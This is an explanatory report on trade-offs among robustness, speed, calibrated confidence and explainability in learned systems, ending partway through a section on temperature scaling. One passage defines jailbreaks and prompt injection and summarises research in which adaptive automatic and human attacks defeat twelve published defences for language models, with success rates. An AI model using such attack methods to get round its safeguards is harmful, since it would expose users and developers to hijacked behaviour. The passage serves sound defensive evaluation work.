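# Trade-offs among robustness, explainability and timely, confident decisions in learned systems

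## The four properties and what it means for them to conflict

A learned system is a computer program that takes its behaviour from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Banks use such systems to screen payments, hospitals to read X-rays and carmakers to steer vehicles, and the output is often acted on without a person intervening. Four properties then matter besides accuracy. Robustness means that the system keeps performing when its inputs are faulty, unfamiliar or chosen by an attacker. Timeliness means that the decision arrives soon enough to be useful. Reliable confidence means that the system's estimated probability of being right matches how often it is right. Explainability means that someone can find out what produced the decision, and check it. Each property has its own research literature. Improving one often makes another worse, for reasons that vary considerably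 from case to case.

### What the Berkeley researchers asked for

The four demands appeared together in *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* (Stoica, Song and colleagues, 2017), a research agenda by fourteen computer scientists. It called for systems that make "timely and safe decisions in unpredictable environments" and withstand sophisticated adversaries. Its nine research goals included "robust decisions" and "explainable decisions".

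The 2017 agenda lists two problems under robust decisions. A system may learn from feedback that is noisy or deliberately false, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did when Twitter users fed it abuse, or it may meet an input unlike anything in its training. In the second case, the agenda proposes that the system detect the unfamiliar input and take a safe action. A self-driving car, for example, might slow down and stop, or hand control to a human operator. The agenda also proposes explicitly training models to decline to predict when they are not confident, which is now called abstention. Several such models could form a chain, ordered from fastest to slowest, in which each either answers or returns "I'm not sure" and passes the case to the next. The agenda also warns that a slightly altered stop sign could make a vehicle read it as a yield sign, and reports no effective defence against such attacks.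 In 2025 the US standards agency, NIST, still called the design of defences ad hoc and fallible in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, because for many tasks nobody has an algorithm with a proof of security.

Stoica and colleagues called a decision explainable if a person can identify which properties of the input were responsible for it and ask what would have happened had they differed. For a diagnosis based on an X-ray, a doctor might ask which feature of the organ led to the diagnosis and whether the result would have changed had that feature been slightly smaller. They proposed a system that records a decision and replays it on altered inputs. For example, an engineer could find the cause of a security camera's false alarm by masking parts of the video until the alarm goes away.

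Sources disagree about what "explainability" and "interpretability" mean. In *The Next Data Revolution*, Stoica (2017) wrote that explainability answers "why" and interpretability answers "how". NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of a framework now under revision, defines them the other way round. This report uses "explanation" to mean an account of what in the input or the computation produced a decision, whichever of the two terms a source uses.

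"Timely" also had two meanings. One is latency, the time between receiving an input and delivering a decision. The other is how soon decisions reflect a change in the world. Stoica pointed out that these conflict. A system that computes every possible answer in advance only has to look one up, but its answers become outdated, while a system that does all its work on fresh data at the moment of decision is slow. He also argued for combining the properties because, once decisions come faster than people can react, nobody can catch a mistake in time, so the decisions have to be robust and explainable from the start. That argument is stronger for robustness than for explainability. If a car makes a decision in a tenth of a second, an explanation can help someone audit the system the following week, but it can't protect a person in front of the car.

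### The obstacle detector

The example used throughout is a vehicle with a detector that takes ten readings of the road ahead every second and must decide whether to brake. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the vehicle travels two metres between readings.

At the core of the detector sits a classifier, a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. This list has two entries, "obstacle" and "clear". The classifier is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, the parameters. For each reading the network computes a raw score *z* for each label, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into numbers that add up to one:

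*p*(obstacle) = e^*z*(obstacle) / (e^*z*(obstacle) + e^*z*(clear))

With scores of 2 for "obstacle" and 0 for "clear" the result is 7.39 / 8.39, or about 0.88.

To set the parameters, engineers train the network on readings with known labels. They run each reading through the network and compute a loss, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Suppose the network gives "obstacle" a probability of 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if there was an obstacle and 2.1 if the road was clear, because "clear" got only 0.12. An automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss. Since a large network can memorise its training data, engineers judge it on test data not used in training. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) describes another held-out set, the calibration data, which is used to correct the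 probabilities because raw softmax outputs are an unreliable guide to how often a network is right. NIST adds that test data should resemble the conditions of expected use, a requirement that is often neglected. If a detector is 99% accurate on footage from sunny Arizona, its accuracy in Norway in January is still unknown.

The detector is robust if it still performs about as well with mud on the lens, in a first snowfall, or when somebody has painted a pattern on a trailer to fool it. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, usually slightly, to make the system get it wrong.

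An obstacle detector's confidence is reliable if, among all readings to which it gives a 0.9 probability of an obstacle, nine in ten contain one. This matters because the sensible probability threshold for braking is rarely one half. If hitting something is 50 times as bad as braking for nothing, braking is the better choice whenever 50*p* exceeds 1 − *p*, or when *p* exceeds about 2%. If the detector reports 1% for readings that contain an obstacle 5% of the time, the car will drive on when it should stop, even though the detector's accuracy score may be excellent.

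To be timely, the detector must first finish each reading within 100 milliseconds, or a backlog builds up. But its output loses value well before then, because the scene keeps changing. *Pylot* (2021), which presents a software platform for assembling self-driving systems from interchangeable parts, introduced "timely accuracy" to measure this loss. This score compares a detector's output with the scene when the output arrives, not with the older scene that the sensor captured. A running time of 35 milliseconds halved the score of a hypothetical pedestrian detector that never makes a mistake. At high driving speeds, fast and inaccurate detectors beat slow and accurate ones. But timely accuracy still measures perception, and good perception scores don't guarantee good driving. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026)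 raises the same problem with newer detectors that adjust their computation to a deadline, because their developers test them on perception metrics but not on how the vehicle then behaves.

Finally, an engineer would learn from an explanation which part of the reading pushed the score towards "obstacle" and whether the vehicle would have braked without that part.

A real detector failed on several of these counts at once in 2018, when an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, with a bicycle. According to Smart Cities Dive's summary of the federal investigation, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but recognised an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before. It did not predict that she would cross, because she was not at a crosswalk, and it could not project her path, because its label for her kept switching between vehicle, pedestrian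 and "other". *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, in IEEE Spectrum, reports that once the system recognised the emergency, a feature named "action suppression" held back any braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added it so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres. At ten readings a second, that is 56 readings with her in view, 12 after the system recognised the emergency, and 2 after the hold expired. The system did alert the human driver during that second, much as the Berkeley agenda had suggested for uncertain cases. But handing over to a person is safe only if the person has time to act, and the driver began to brake only after the impact.

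### Three kinds of conflict

Cresswell examined five properties (fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and the measurement of uncertainty), which do not include time. For each of the ten pairs, he found at least one way in which a technique for improving one property harms the other. He was looking for harm and deliberately left out cases where two properties help each other. His survey shows that conflicts are easy to run into, but it cannot show that they are unavoidable, and he asks theorists for proofs that would identify the truly irreconcilable cases.

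Conflicts fall into three kinds, according to what would remove them. Some are hard limits that no method can avoid. Some are side effects of a particular method. The rest are budget conflicts, in which two properties draw on the same limited time, computing or data.

Some errors are unavoidable because the input lacks the information needed for a better decision. Suppose that in heavy rain a certain blurred camera reading comes from a real obstacle 30% of the time and from an empty road 70% of the time. Answering "clear" is then wrong 30% of the time and answering "obstacle" is wrong 70% of the time, so no network of any size can get below 30% from that reading alone. The detector could become more confident by waiting for the next reading, which may be sharper, but its decision would come later. NIST cites a proven limit on abstention, which is that when unfamiliar inputs overlap with familiar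 ones, it is sometimes impossible to detect the unfamiliar ones reliably. It also cites a proof that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them robustly, so adding a separate detector doesn't avoid the difficulty. Engineers should first check the assumptions behind such proofs, because changing the system can change which assumptions hold. For example, adding a radar gives the detector information beyond the blurred camera reading.

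Side effects are harder to recognise because from the outside they look just like hard limits. In *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of where they come from. They argue that each property requires the system's behaviour to stay stable under certain changes. Robustness requires stability when the environment changes, while explainability requires the output to ignore irrelevant changes and respond predictably to relevant ones. Accuracy on the training data requires no such stability, so a system can improve it by using any correlation that holds there. If most obstacles in the training footage have brake lights, a network that relies on brake lights will do well on test data from the same roads and badly on a fallen tree. A training method that suppresses everything resembling a shortcut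 will reduce accuracy more than necessary, because it removes useful signals along with the unstable ones.

To illustrate this, Binkyte and colleagues generated artificial hospital records in which they knew what caused what, and trained several models to predict which patients would return within 30 days. One model had a blanket penalty against any influence of age. The penalty reduced accuracy and explainability without improving robustness, because it also weakened the legitimate route by which age shows up in laboratory results. Another model, built using the causal diagram, dropped only the illegitimate variables and scored best on fairness, privacy and explainability. A third, with partial causal knowledge and training data from many hospitals, did better than the second at a hospital absent from all the models' training data. So a trade-off can shrink when the method is better targeted.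 The experiment doesn't show how often this will happen in practice, because it used one synthetic dataset, chosen to show the effect clearly, and engineers seldom have the causal diagram for a real problem. Binkyte and colleagues accept that some tensions, such as the one between strong privacy and usefulness, may never fully resolve.

Budget conflicts are the most mundane kind. Say that one pass through the detector's network takes 20 milliseconds. Running five slightly different networks and checking whether they agree gives a better idea of how far to trust the answer, but it uses the whole 100 milliseconds and leaves no time for an explanation that needs further passes. Explanation and confidence conflict here only because time is short, and a second processor would solve the problem. Data can also run short. Engineers cannot train on the labelled readings they hold back for calibration,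 and Cresswell notes that splitting the calibration data among several groups leaves each group's guarantee based on fewer examples, and so more subject to chance.

Real cases often mix hard limits with design decisions. Uber's one-second hold partly reflects a hard limit, because gathering enough evidence to tell false alarms from real ones takes time. But fixing the delay at one second, whatever the distance to the obstacle, was a design decision, and a poor one when the system predicted a collision in 1.2 seconds.

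### The Pareto frontier

Suppose that engineers have built three versions of the detector and measured each on ordinary readings and on readings that an attacker has altered.

| Design | Correct on ordinary readings | Correct on attacked readings | Time per reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 45% | 30 ms |
| B | 90% | 70% | 90 ms |
| C | 88% | 60% | 20 ms |

If we ignore the last column, design C is worse than B on both ordinary and attacked readings, so nobody who cares only about these two numbers has a reason to choose it. Economists say that B dominates C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, since A is better on ordinary readings and B on attacked ones, so choosing between them involves a trade-off. The designs that no other design dominates make up the Pareto frontier.

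NIST recommends comparing defences on a plot of this kind and warns that in most cases there is no mathematically best point on the frontier. Choosing between A and B requires knowing how often attacks occur, which the table does not show. If a share *q* of readings is under attack, A is right 96 − 51*q* per cent of the time and B is right 90 − 20*q* per cent, so A is right more often when *q* is below about 19%. This calculation makes A look better than it is, because attackers target the readings that matter instead of striking at random.

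When the last column is included, B no longer dominates C, because C is the fastest of the three, and all three designs are on the frontier. Whether a design is "simply worse" therefore depends on which properties were measured, and a researcher who reports only two of the four can make a design look dominated or dominant. This is why NIST wants the attributes evaluated together for every new defence, despite the extra work.

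The plot also helps distinguish the three kinds of conflict. The frontier in the table runs through existing designs, so new designs can move it. If a new training method yields 95% on ordinary readings and 70% on attacked ones within 30 milliseconds, then most of the sacrifice that B seemed to require was a side effect of the old method. If a faster processor cuts B's time to 45 milliseconds without changing its accuracy, then part of the conflict came from a limited computing budget. A hard limit is a region of the plot that no design can ever reach. An empty region on today's plot is weak evidence of a hard limit, because there may be a method that reaches it that nobody has found yet.

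Choosing a point on the frontier is a value judgement rather than a technical question. According to NIST, analysis can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but the choice depends on the values at stake in the particular use. A delivery robot at walking pace can stop dead whenever its detector is unsure, though its parcel will be late. A lorry on a motorway can't stop dead whenever its detector is unsure, so its engineers may have good reason to pick a different design from the same table.

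## Robustness to faulty inputs and to attacks, and its price in accuracy

Driving software can misread the road by accident or because of an attack. In *A.I. Robustness*, a survey of around 370 papers, Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2025) mention an example of each from Tesla cars. Tesla's software once mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light, and security researchers fooled Autopilot with stickers on the ground. Tocchetti and colleagues object that some earlier surveys covered only attacks, although accidental errors are a common threat in real use.

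The two kinds of failure need separate tests, because a detector can pass every test with random noise and still be easy to fool. Suppose the obstacle detector bases its decision on the average of 10,000 pixel values. Electronic noise that moves each pixel up or down by one unit at random shifts the average by only about 0.01, because most of the movements cancel. An attacker who knows how the detector works can move every pixel by one unit in the same harmful direction, which shifts the average by a full unit. The attack has a hundred times the effect of the noise, although each pixel changes by the same amount.

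Protection against attacks doesn't guarantee protection against accidents either. Researchers who study attacks on images usually limit the attacker to changes of about 3% in each pixel, so that a person would hardly notice them. Fog changes pixels by much more and washes out edges across the whole picture, so training a network to ignore 3% changes may not expose it to anything like fog.

### Accuracy on damaged inputs

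The simplest way to measure robustness to accidents is to damage labelled test images and count how many the network still classifies correctly. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) turned this into a standard test called ImageNet-C. The test applies 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, snow and fog, to images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each kind is applied at five strengths, giving 75 corruptions in total.

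A network may do well on this test merely because it is good at classifying photographs in general, so the benchmark also has a relative score. This is the number of percentage points of accuracy that a network loses between clean and damaged images, divided by the number that AlexNet, a network from 2012, loses on the same images. Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 44% of clean photographs and 84% of foggy ones, while a newer network misclassifies 24% and 64%. The newer network is much better in fog, but both lose 40 points, so its relative score is 1. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness* found roughly this pattern when it compared AlexNet with ResNet, a leading design of 2015. Networks had become more accurate on clean images, but damage still lowered their accuracy by about as much as before. The paper also presented three methods that reduced the effect of damage without lowering accuracy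 on clean images.

Later methods did better, at least on small images. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, includes a test on damaged versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as horse and ship. The two leading models, from 2021 and 2022, get 92.78% of the damaged images right and more than 96.5% of the clean ones. An ordinary network, RobustBench's baseline in its ranking for attacks, gets 94.78% of clean images right, so resistance to this kind of damage came with no visible loss of accuracy on clean images. One of the leaders combines several networks after deleting 95% of their connections, and the other trains on blended and noisy images. Different methods lead the ranking for attacks.

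The weakness of a fixed list of damage is that engineers know what is on it and can train a system on similar damage. If the list doesn't include mud on the lens, a good score is weak evidence that the system can handle it. A good score is even weaker evidence about distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use, as when a detector is first used in a Norwegian winter.

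### The worst change within a bound

To measure robustness to attacks, researchers limit how much the input can be changed and search for the most harmful change within that limit. On CIFAR-10, the attacker can usually change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. An image counts as correct only if the network still classifies it correctly after the attack. Under this test, the ordinary network's accuracy falls from 94.78% to 0.0%.

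The main defence is adversarial training, which means training on attacked versions of the inputs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write its aim as a minimum over a maximum:

min over *θ* of E [ max over *δ* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) ], with every |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ *ε*

Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, *f* the network, *θ* its parameters, *L* the loss, *δ* the change to the image, *ε* the budget for that change, and E the average over the training data. The inner part is the highest loss that any change within the budget can cause. The outer part is the search for parameters that make this worst-case loss as low as possible on average.

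Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so engineers approximate it with a method called projected gradient descent. They begin with a small random change. Next they compute the gradient, which gives for each pixel the direction in which a slight change would raise the loss, and they move every pixel a fixed step that way:

*δ* ← clip(*δ* + *α* · sign(gradient of *L*), −*ε*, +*ε*)

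The clipping returns any pixel that has exceeded the budget to its limit. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses ten steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A pixel can therefore reach its limit in about four steps, and later steps can move it back if the gradient changes direction. After the tenth step, the engineers adjust the network's parameters to lower its loss on the altered image, with the original label. The old attacks are then out of date, so the procedure computes new ones for each batch of images.

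Ten steps of search find a harmful change but not always the worst one, so the measured accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the true figure. Formal verification and randomised smoothing replace the search with a proof, but they take considerable computing time. The budget also excludes much of what an attacker can do on a real road. A sticker, for example, changes a few pixels by far more than 8 and leaves the rest alone. Tsipras and colleagues also mention rotating, shifting or bending an image, and note that the right set of allowed changes depends on the application.

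### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A defence can make an attack fail without making the network robust. Projected gradient descent needs a usable gradient, so a defence that scrambles the gradient will stop it, but other search methods can still find the harmful changes. RobustBench therefore uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, some of which follow the gradient while others use only the network's outputs. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the ranking, reports that AutoAttack gave better estimates of robustness than the original publications in almost every case. After large corrections, one defence from a leading conference in 2020 scores 0.26% in the ranking, and another from 2019 scores 0.28%.

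AutoAttack is itself a fixed test, and some defences withstand it better than they withstand an attacker who has studied them. RobustBench records several cases:

- A design from 2021 added an extra block to an existing robust network and scored 71.28% against AutoAttack. Attacks computed on the original network and then applied to the new design brought it down to 64.20%, less than the 66.56% of the network it was built on.
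- MeanSparse, an add-on from 2024, seemed to lift the best available model from 73.71% to 75.28%. A tailored attack cut this to 73.10%, so the add-on probably does nothing against a determined attacker.

The maintainers of RobustBench agree that tailored attacks are valuable, but point out that they take a lot of time and cannot be standardised. As a compromise, they use a fixed test, restrict which models may enter, and welcome attacks from outsiders that lower a model's score. In April 2026 the model by Bartoldson and colleagues still led the ranking, with an accuracy of 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under attack.

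Robustness is harder to test in language models because there is no agreed limit on what an attacker may write. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page or an email so that a model processing it for someone else follows them. Developers often test defences against a fixed list of old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) sets out to show that such tests are weak evidence that a defence works.

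They took 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, and for each one picked the attack they thought most likely to work. Three of their four kinds of attack were automatic: one followed gradients, one used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks, and one generated successive variations of promising texts. All three repeatedly propose candidates, score the defended model's responses and use the best candidates to propose better ones. The fourth kind came from more than 500 human participants in an online contest.

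| How the defence works | Defences | Success of adaptive automatic attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for the first two, 98% for RPO |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, every case tried, 96% |
| Screens text with a separate classifier | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
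| Relies on a check hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case tried; 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knows its design |

The defenses did far better on fixed tests. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as little as 1% of the attacks in a standard collection, and MetaSecAlign had reported 2%. MetaSecAlign's failure also fits earlier findings from research on images. Training on ready-made attacks teaches a model to resist those attacks, but not necessarily others. Nasr and colleagues note that only training with attacks recomputed as the model learns has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kind of attack used.

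People still did better than the automatic search, which succeeded in 69% of a selected subset of cases, while the human contestants together succeeded in all of them. The comparison is uneven because it sets several hundred people against one program, but a defence on the open internet also faces many attackers.

The 12 defences were tested on different benchmarks, so the attack success rates in the table can't be used to rank them. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. The rates therefore describe a determined attacker rather than the average attempt, and the researchers accept that classifiers that screen text are useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. A failed attack proves little about a defence's security, though the failure of a strong attack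 is the best evidence a test can provide.

The screening classifiers also illustrate the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Many of the successful attack texts looked harmless, and the classifiers could have caught them only by flagging much more innocent text. Researchers have disputed since 2018 whether image classifiers must make a similar trade-off.

### Why resisting attacks can cost accuracy

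Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial problem in which robustness unavoidably reduces accuracy. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature has the same sign as the label 95% of the time and the opposite sign otherwise. Each of *d* weak features is drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred at *η* when the label is +1 and at −*η* when it is −1, where *η* is a tiny positive number.

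If *d* = 10,000 and *η* = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. The average of the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its expected value of 0.03 is three standard deviations from zero and its sign is correct about 99.9% of the time. A classifier designed for the highest ordinary accuracy should therefore rely on the weak features and mostly ignore the strong one.

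An attacker who can move every feature by up to 2*η*, or 0.06, can't change the sign of the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1. But the attacker can shift the centre of each weak feature from 0.03 on the correct side of zero to 0.03 on the wrong side, which gives their average the wrong sign about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the weak features therefore drops from nearly perfect accuracy to being wrong almost every time, while one that uses only the strong feature stays at 95% accuracy.

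No combination of the strong and weak features can be both accurate and robust. This can be proved by counting the cases in which the features conflict. In ordinary data, the strong feature disagrees with both the label and the weak features in 5% of cases. A classifier makes an error whenever it follows the strong feature in one of these conflicts. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes errors in only 1% of all cases, so it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of the conflicts.

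The attacker turns the other 95% of cases into conflicts too. They look exactly like the natural ones, but this time the strong feature is right. Since the classifier can't tell them apart, it again sides with the strong feature at most a fifth of the time, and a fifth of 95% is 19%. A classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy thus has at most 19% accuracy under attack. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability *p* and the classifier's ordinary error rate is at most *e*, then

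accuracy under attack ≤ *e* · *p* / (1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.95 the factor is 19. A classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy can therefore reach at most 76% under attack. At 95% ordinary accuracy the limit rises to 95%, which the strong feature alone achieves. Neither more training data nor a new training method would help, because the result holds even for a classifier that knows the exact distribution. This is a hard limit in the sense of the previous section, though a new sensor could lift it.

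Real images might not resemble this construction, so Tsipras and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10. Their ordinary network classified 92.20% of clean images correctly. Adversarial training reduced this to 89.64% with perturbations of up to 2/255, 86.54% with 4/255, and 79.57% with 8/255, but accuracy under attacks of the largest size rose from zero to 41.93%. Training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images regained five points of ordinary accuracy and lost more than four points under attack. With few training examples, however, adversarial training sometimes improved ordinary accuracy, especially on handwritten digits, because the altered images served as extra data. This benefit faded as the training set grew. *A.I. Robustness* cites studies by other groups that found the same trade-off, including a comparison of 18 existing image classifiers.

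If there is a trade-off, engineers would like to control it. Zhang and colleagues offered a way in 2019 with a method called TRADES, whose objective has a separate term for each goal:

min over *θ* of E [ *L*(*f*(*x*; *θ*), *y*) + *β* · max over *δ* of *D*(*f*(*x*; *θ*), *f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*)) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second, *D* measures how much the network's output probabilities change when an attacker alters the image. *D* is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The second term doesn't use the correct label, so it rewards stable outputs whether or not they are correct. The number *β* sets the relative weight of the two terms.

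Suppose the detector gives an obstacle a probability of 0.9 on the clean reading and 0.6 under attack. The ordinary loss is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. Another version of the detector gives 0.7 both times, for a loss of 0.36 and no divergence. With *β* = 1, the first version is slightly better, with a total of 0.33 against 0.36. With *β* = 5, the value that Bartoldson and colleagues use, the first version's total rises to 1.24 and training favours the second. A high *β* therefore pushes a network towards answers that are less confident but change less under attack.

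### How much of the price is avoidable

Yang and colleagues disputed in 2020 that real images involve a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. They argued that in common image collections, pictures of different classes differ by much more than an attacker is allowed to change a picture. If every cat picture differs from every dog picture by more than twice the attacker's limit, no permitted change to a cat picture can bring it as close to a dog picture as to the original. A classifier that always chose the class of the nearest genuine image would then be right on both clean and attacked images. On this view, accuracy falls because training methods fail to find such a classifier, even though one exists.

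The argument shows that such a classifier exists for a given set of images, but not that anyone can learn it from examples. The artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues illustrates the difference. With 10,000 weak features, any two examples from opposite classes will almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, about fifty times the attacker's limit of 0.06. A researcher who measured only the distances between examples would conclude that robustness required no loss of accuracy, which is provably false for this problem. Real images have far more structure than independent random numbers, so Yang and colleagues may still be right about them, but distances between examples are not enough to establish that.

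The record of actual systems is more informative. All of these figures for CIFAR-10 come from RobustBench, with a budget of 8/255 or very close to it:

| Training method | Year | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Larger network, extra images | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
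| 50 million synthetic images | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 300 million synthetic images | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

In 2018 a robust network was 7.6 points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary network in the first row. By 2024 the difference was 1.1 points, and accuracy under attack had risen by 30 points. Two other systems in the ranking, which combine a robust network with a second one, classify more than 95% of clean images correctly and still reach between 68% and 70% under attack. Most of the early loss in accuracy on CIFAR-10 was therefore due to the methods or a shortage of data, because more images and larger networks could not have overcome a hard limit. However, the comparison favors the robust models, which are often much larger than the ordinary network in the table and were trained on far more images. The best ordinary classifiers now get close to 100% of clean CIFAR-10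 images right, about six points more than the 2024 robust network.

Accuracy under attack remains far behind, and Bartoldson and colleagues tried to find out why. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = *A* / *N*^*a* + *B* / *D*^*b* + *E*

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training images. Larger networks and more data shrink the first two terms, but *E* is constant. After converting the loss back into accuracy, the researchers found that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing and perfect synthetic images. Getting close to that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024. Their own record model took a little over 10^21 operations.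 The formula was fitted to models that score in the low seventies at best, so the 90% figure is a long extrapolation.

To check whether people could do better, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best model had misclassified. If we assume that a person would get all the other images right, average human accuracy comes to 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. The researchers considered the labels of 727 images no longer valid because too few of the judges (the three people and GPT-4) recognised the original class. In many of these, the attack had produced a clear picture of something else, so an image labelled "horse" no longer looked like a horse to anybody. When the researchers removed the 727 images, their model's score rose to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

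Three judges from the team that built the model are a small and not very independent sample, and the close match between 90.46% and the plateau may be partly luck. But the invalid images are a problem for both sides of the dispute. The standard test assumes that a change of 8 units per colour value never alters what a picture shows, and sometimes it does, so some of the missing accuracy is due to the rules of the test. Bartoldson and colleagues expect better algorithms and network designs to recover more of the remaining 16 points, between 74% and 90%, than computing power alone.

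There has been little visible progress on those 16 points since then. In April 2026 the ranking for CIFAR-10 contained no entry from 2025 or 2026. The methods may be near their limit, or researchers may have lost interest in a small image benchmark now that many of them study attacks on language models. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, the leading model on RobustBench scores 75.22% on clean images and 42.66% under attack, so the success with ten classes has not carried over to a harder task. Training on ImageNet takes even more computing, and *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) identifies the computing needed to generate attacks during training as the main obstacle to larger models and datasets.

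An average loss in accuracy can also hide much larger losses in some classes. Cresswell cites several studies in which adversarial training widened the differences in accuracy between classes. Suppose that cyclists appear in one in twenty of the obstacle detector's readings. An average loss of 1.1 points would be easy to accept if it were spread evenly, but if all the added errors involved cyclists, the detector would miss 22 more of them in every hundred.

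## How confidence is measured and used to abstain

A detector that misses cyclists does less harm if its confidence is low when it misses them, because the vehicle can then slow down or rely on another sensor. This requires the stated probabilities to be right on average and wrong decisions to get lower confidence than right ones. A system can have either property without the other.

### Calibration

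Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every probability *p*,

P(the label is right, given that the confidence is *p*) = *p*

This is the reliable confidence described earlier, written as a formula. Nobody can check it exactly, because confidence can take any value and few decisions share the same one. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts decisions into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin *b* by its share of the *n* decisions:

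ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *n*) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose the obstacle detector makes 100 decisions. It makes 60 with 95% confidence and gets 51 right, which is 85%. It makes the other 40 with 70% confidence and gets 28 right, which is 70%. The gap is 0.10 in the first bin and zero in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. The ECE does not show that all of the calibration error is in the high-confidence decisions, which a vehicle would act on immediately. A reliability diagram would show this because it plots accuracy against confidence for each bin.

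ECE also depends on where the bins begin and end, because opposite errors inside a bin cancel. Suppose half the decisions in the top bin have 91% confidence and are right 99% of the time, while the other half have 99% confidence and are right 91% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. Narrower bins would expose these errors, but each would hold fewer decisions and be more subject to chance. A perfectly calibrated detector that makes ten decisions at 70% confidence gets exactly seven right only about a quarter of the time, and any other result makes the ECE show a calibration error that the detector doesn't have.

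A useless forecast can also get a perfect ECE. If 90% of readings show a clear road, a program that ignores the camera and always reports a 90% chance of a clear road has an ECE of zero. A vehicle that brakes whenever the chance of an obstacle exceeds 2% would then brake at every reading, because the program always puts that chance at 10%.

Researchers therefore often report the Brier score as well, which is the average squared difference between the confidence *p* and the outcome *y* (1 if the decision was right, 0 if it was wrong):

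Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*p* − *y*)²

A lower Brier score is better. In *ConfidenceBench*, a test of language models, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) prefer the Brier score to expected calibration error (ECE) because it needs no bins and is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability it actually assigns. For a decision with an 85% chance of being right, reporting 95% gives an expected score of 0.1375, and reporting 85% gives 0.1275.

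The detector with the 100 decisions has a Brier score of 0.1665. Lowering its 95% confidences to 85% improves the score to 0.1605. A constant forecast of 79%, the detector's overall accuracy, scores 0.1659. The corrected detector and the constant forecast both have an ECE of zero, so only the Brier score shows that the corrected detector is more informative. But a network can lower its Brier score just by getting more answers right, so the score doesn't measure calibration alone.

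### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues showed that calibration had worsened as networks became more accurate. On CIFAR-100, a five-layer network with a 1998 design had an ECE of 4.85%, while a much more accurate 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%. They suspected that the training loss was the cause, because a network that already classifies almost all of its training examples correctly can lower the loss further by becoming more confident about them. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the loss rose, so the network classified more images correctly but its probabilities got worse.

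Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by the same number *T* before the softmax:

*p*(obstacle) = e^(*z*(obstacle)/*T*) / (e^(*z*(obstacle)/*T*) + e^(*z*(clear)/*T*))

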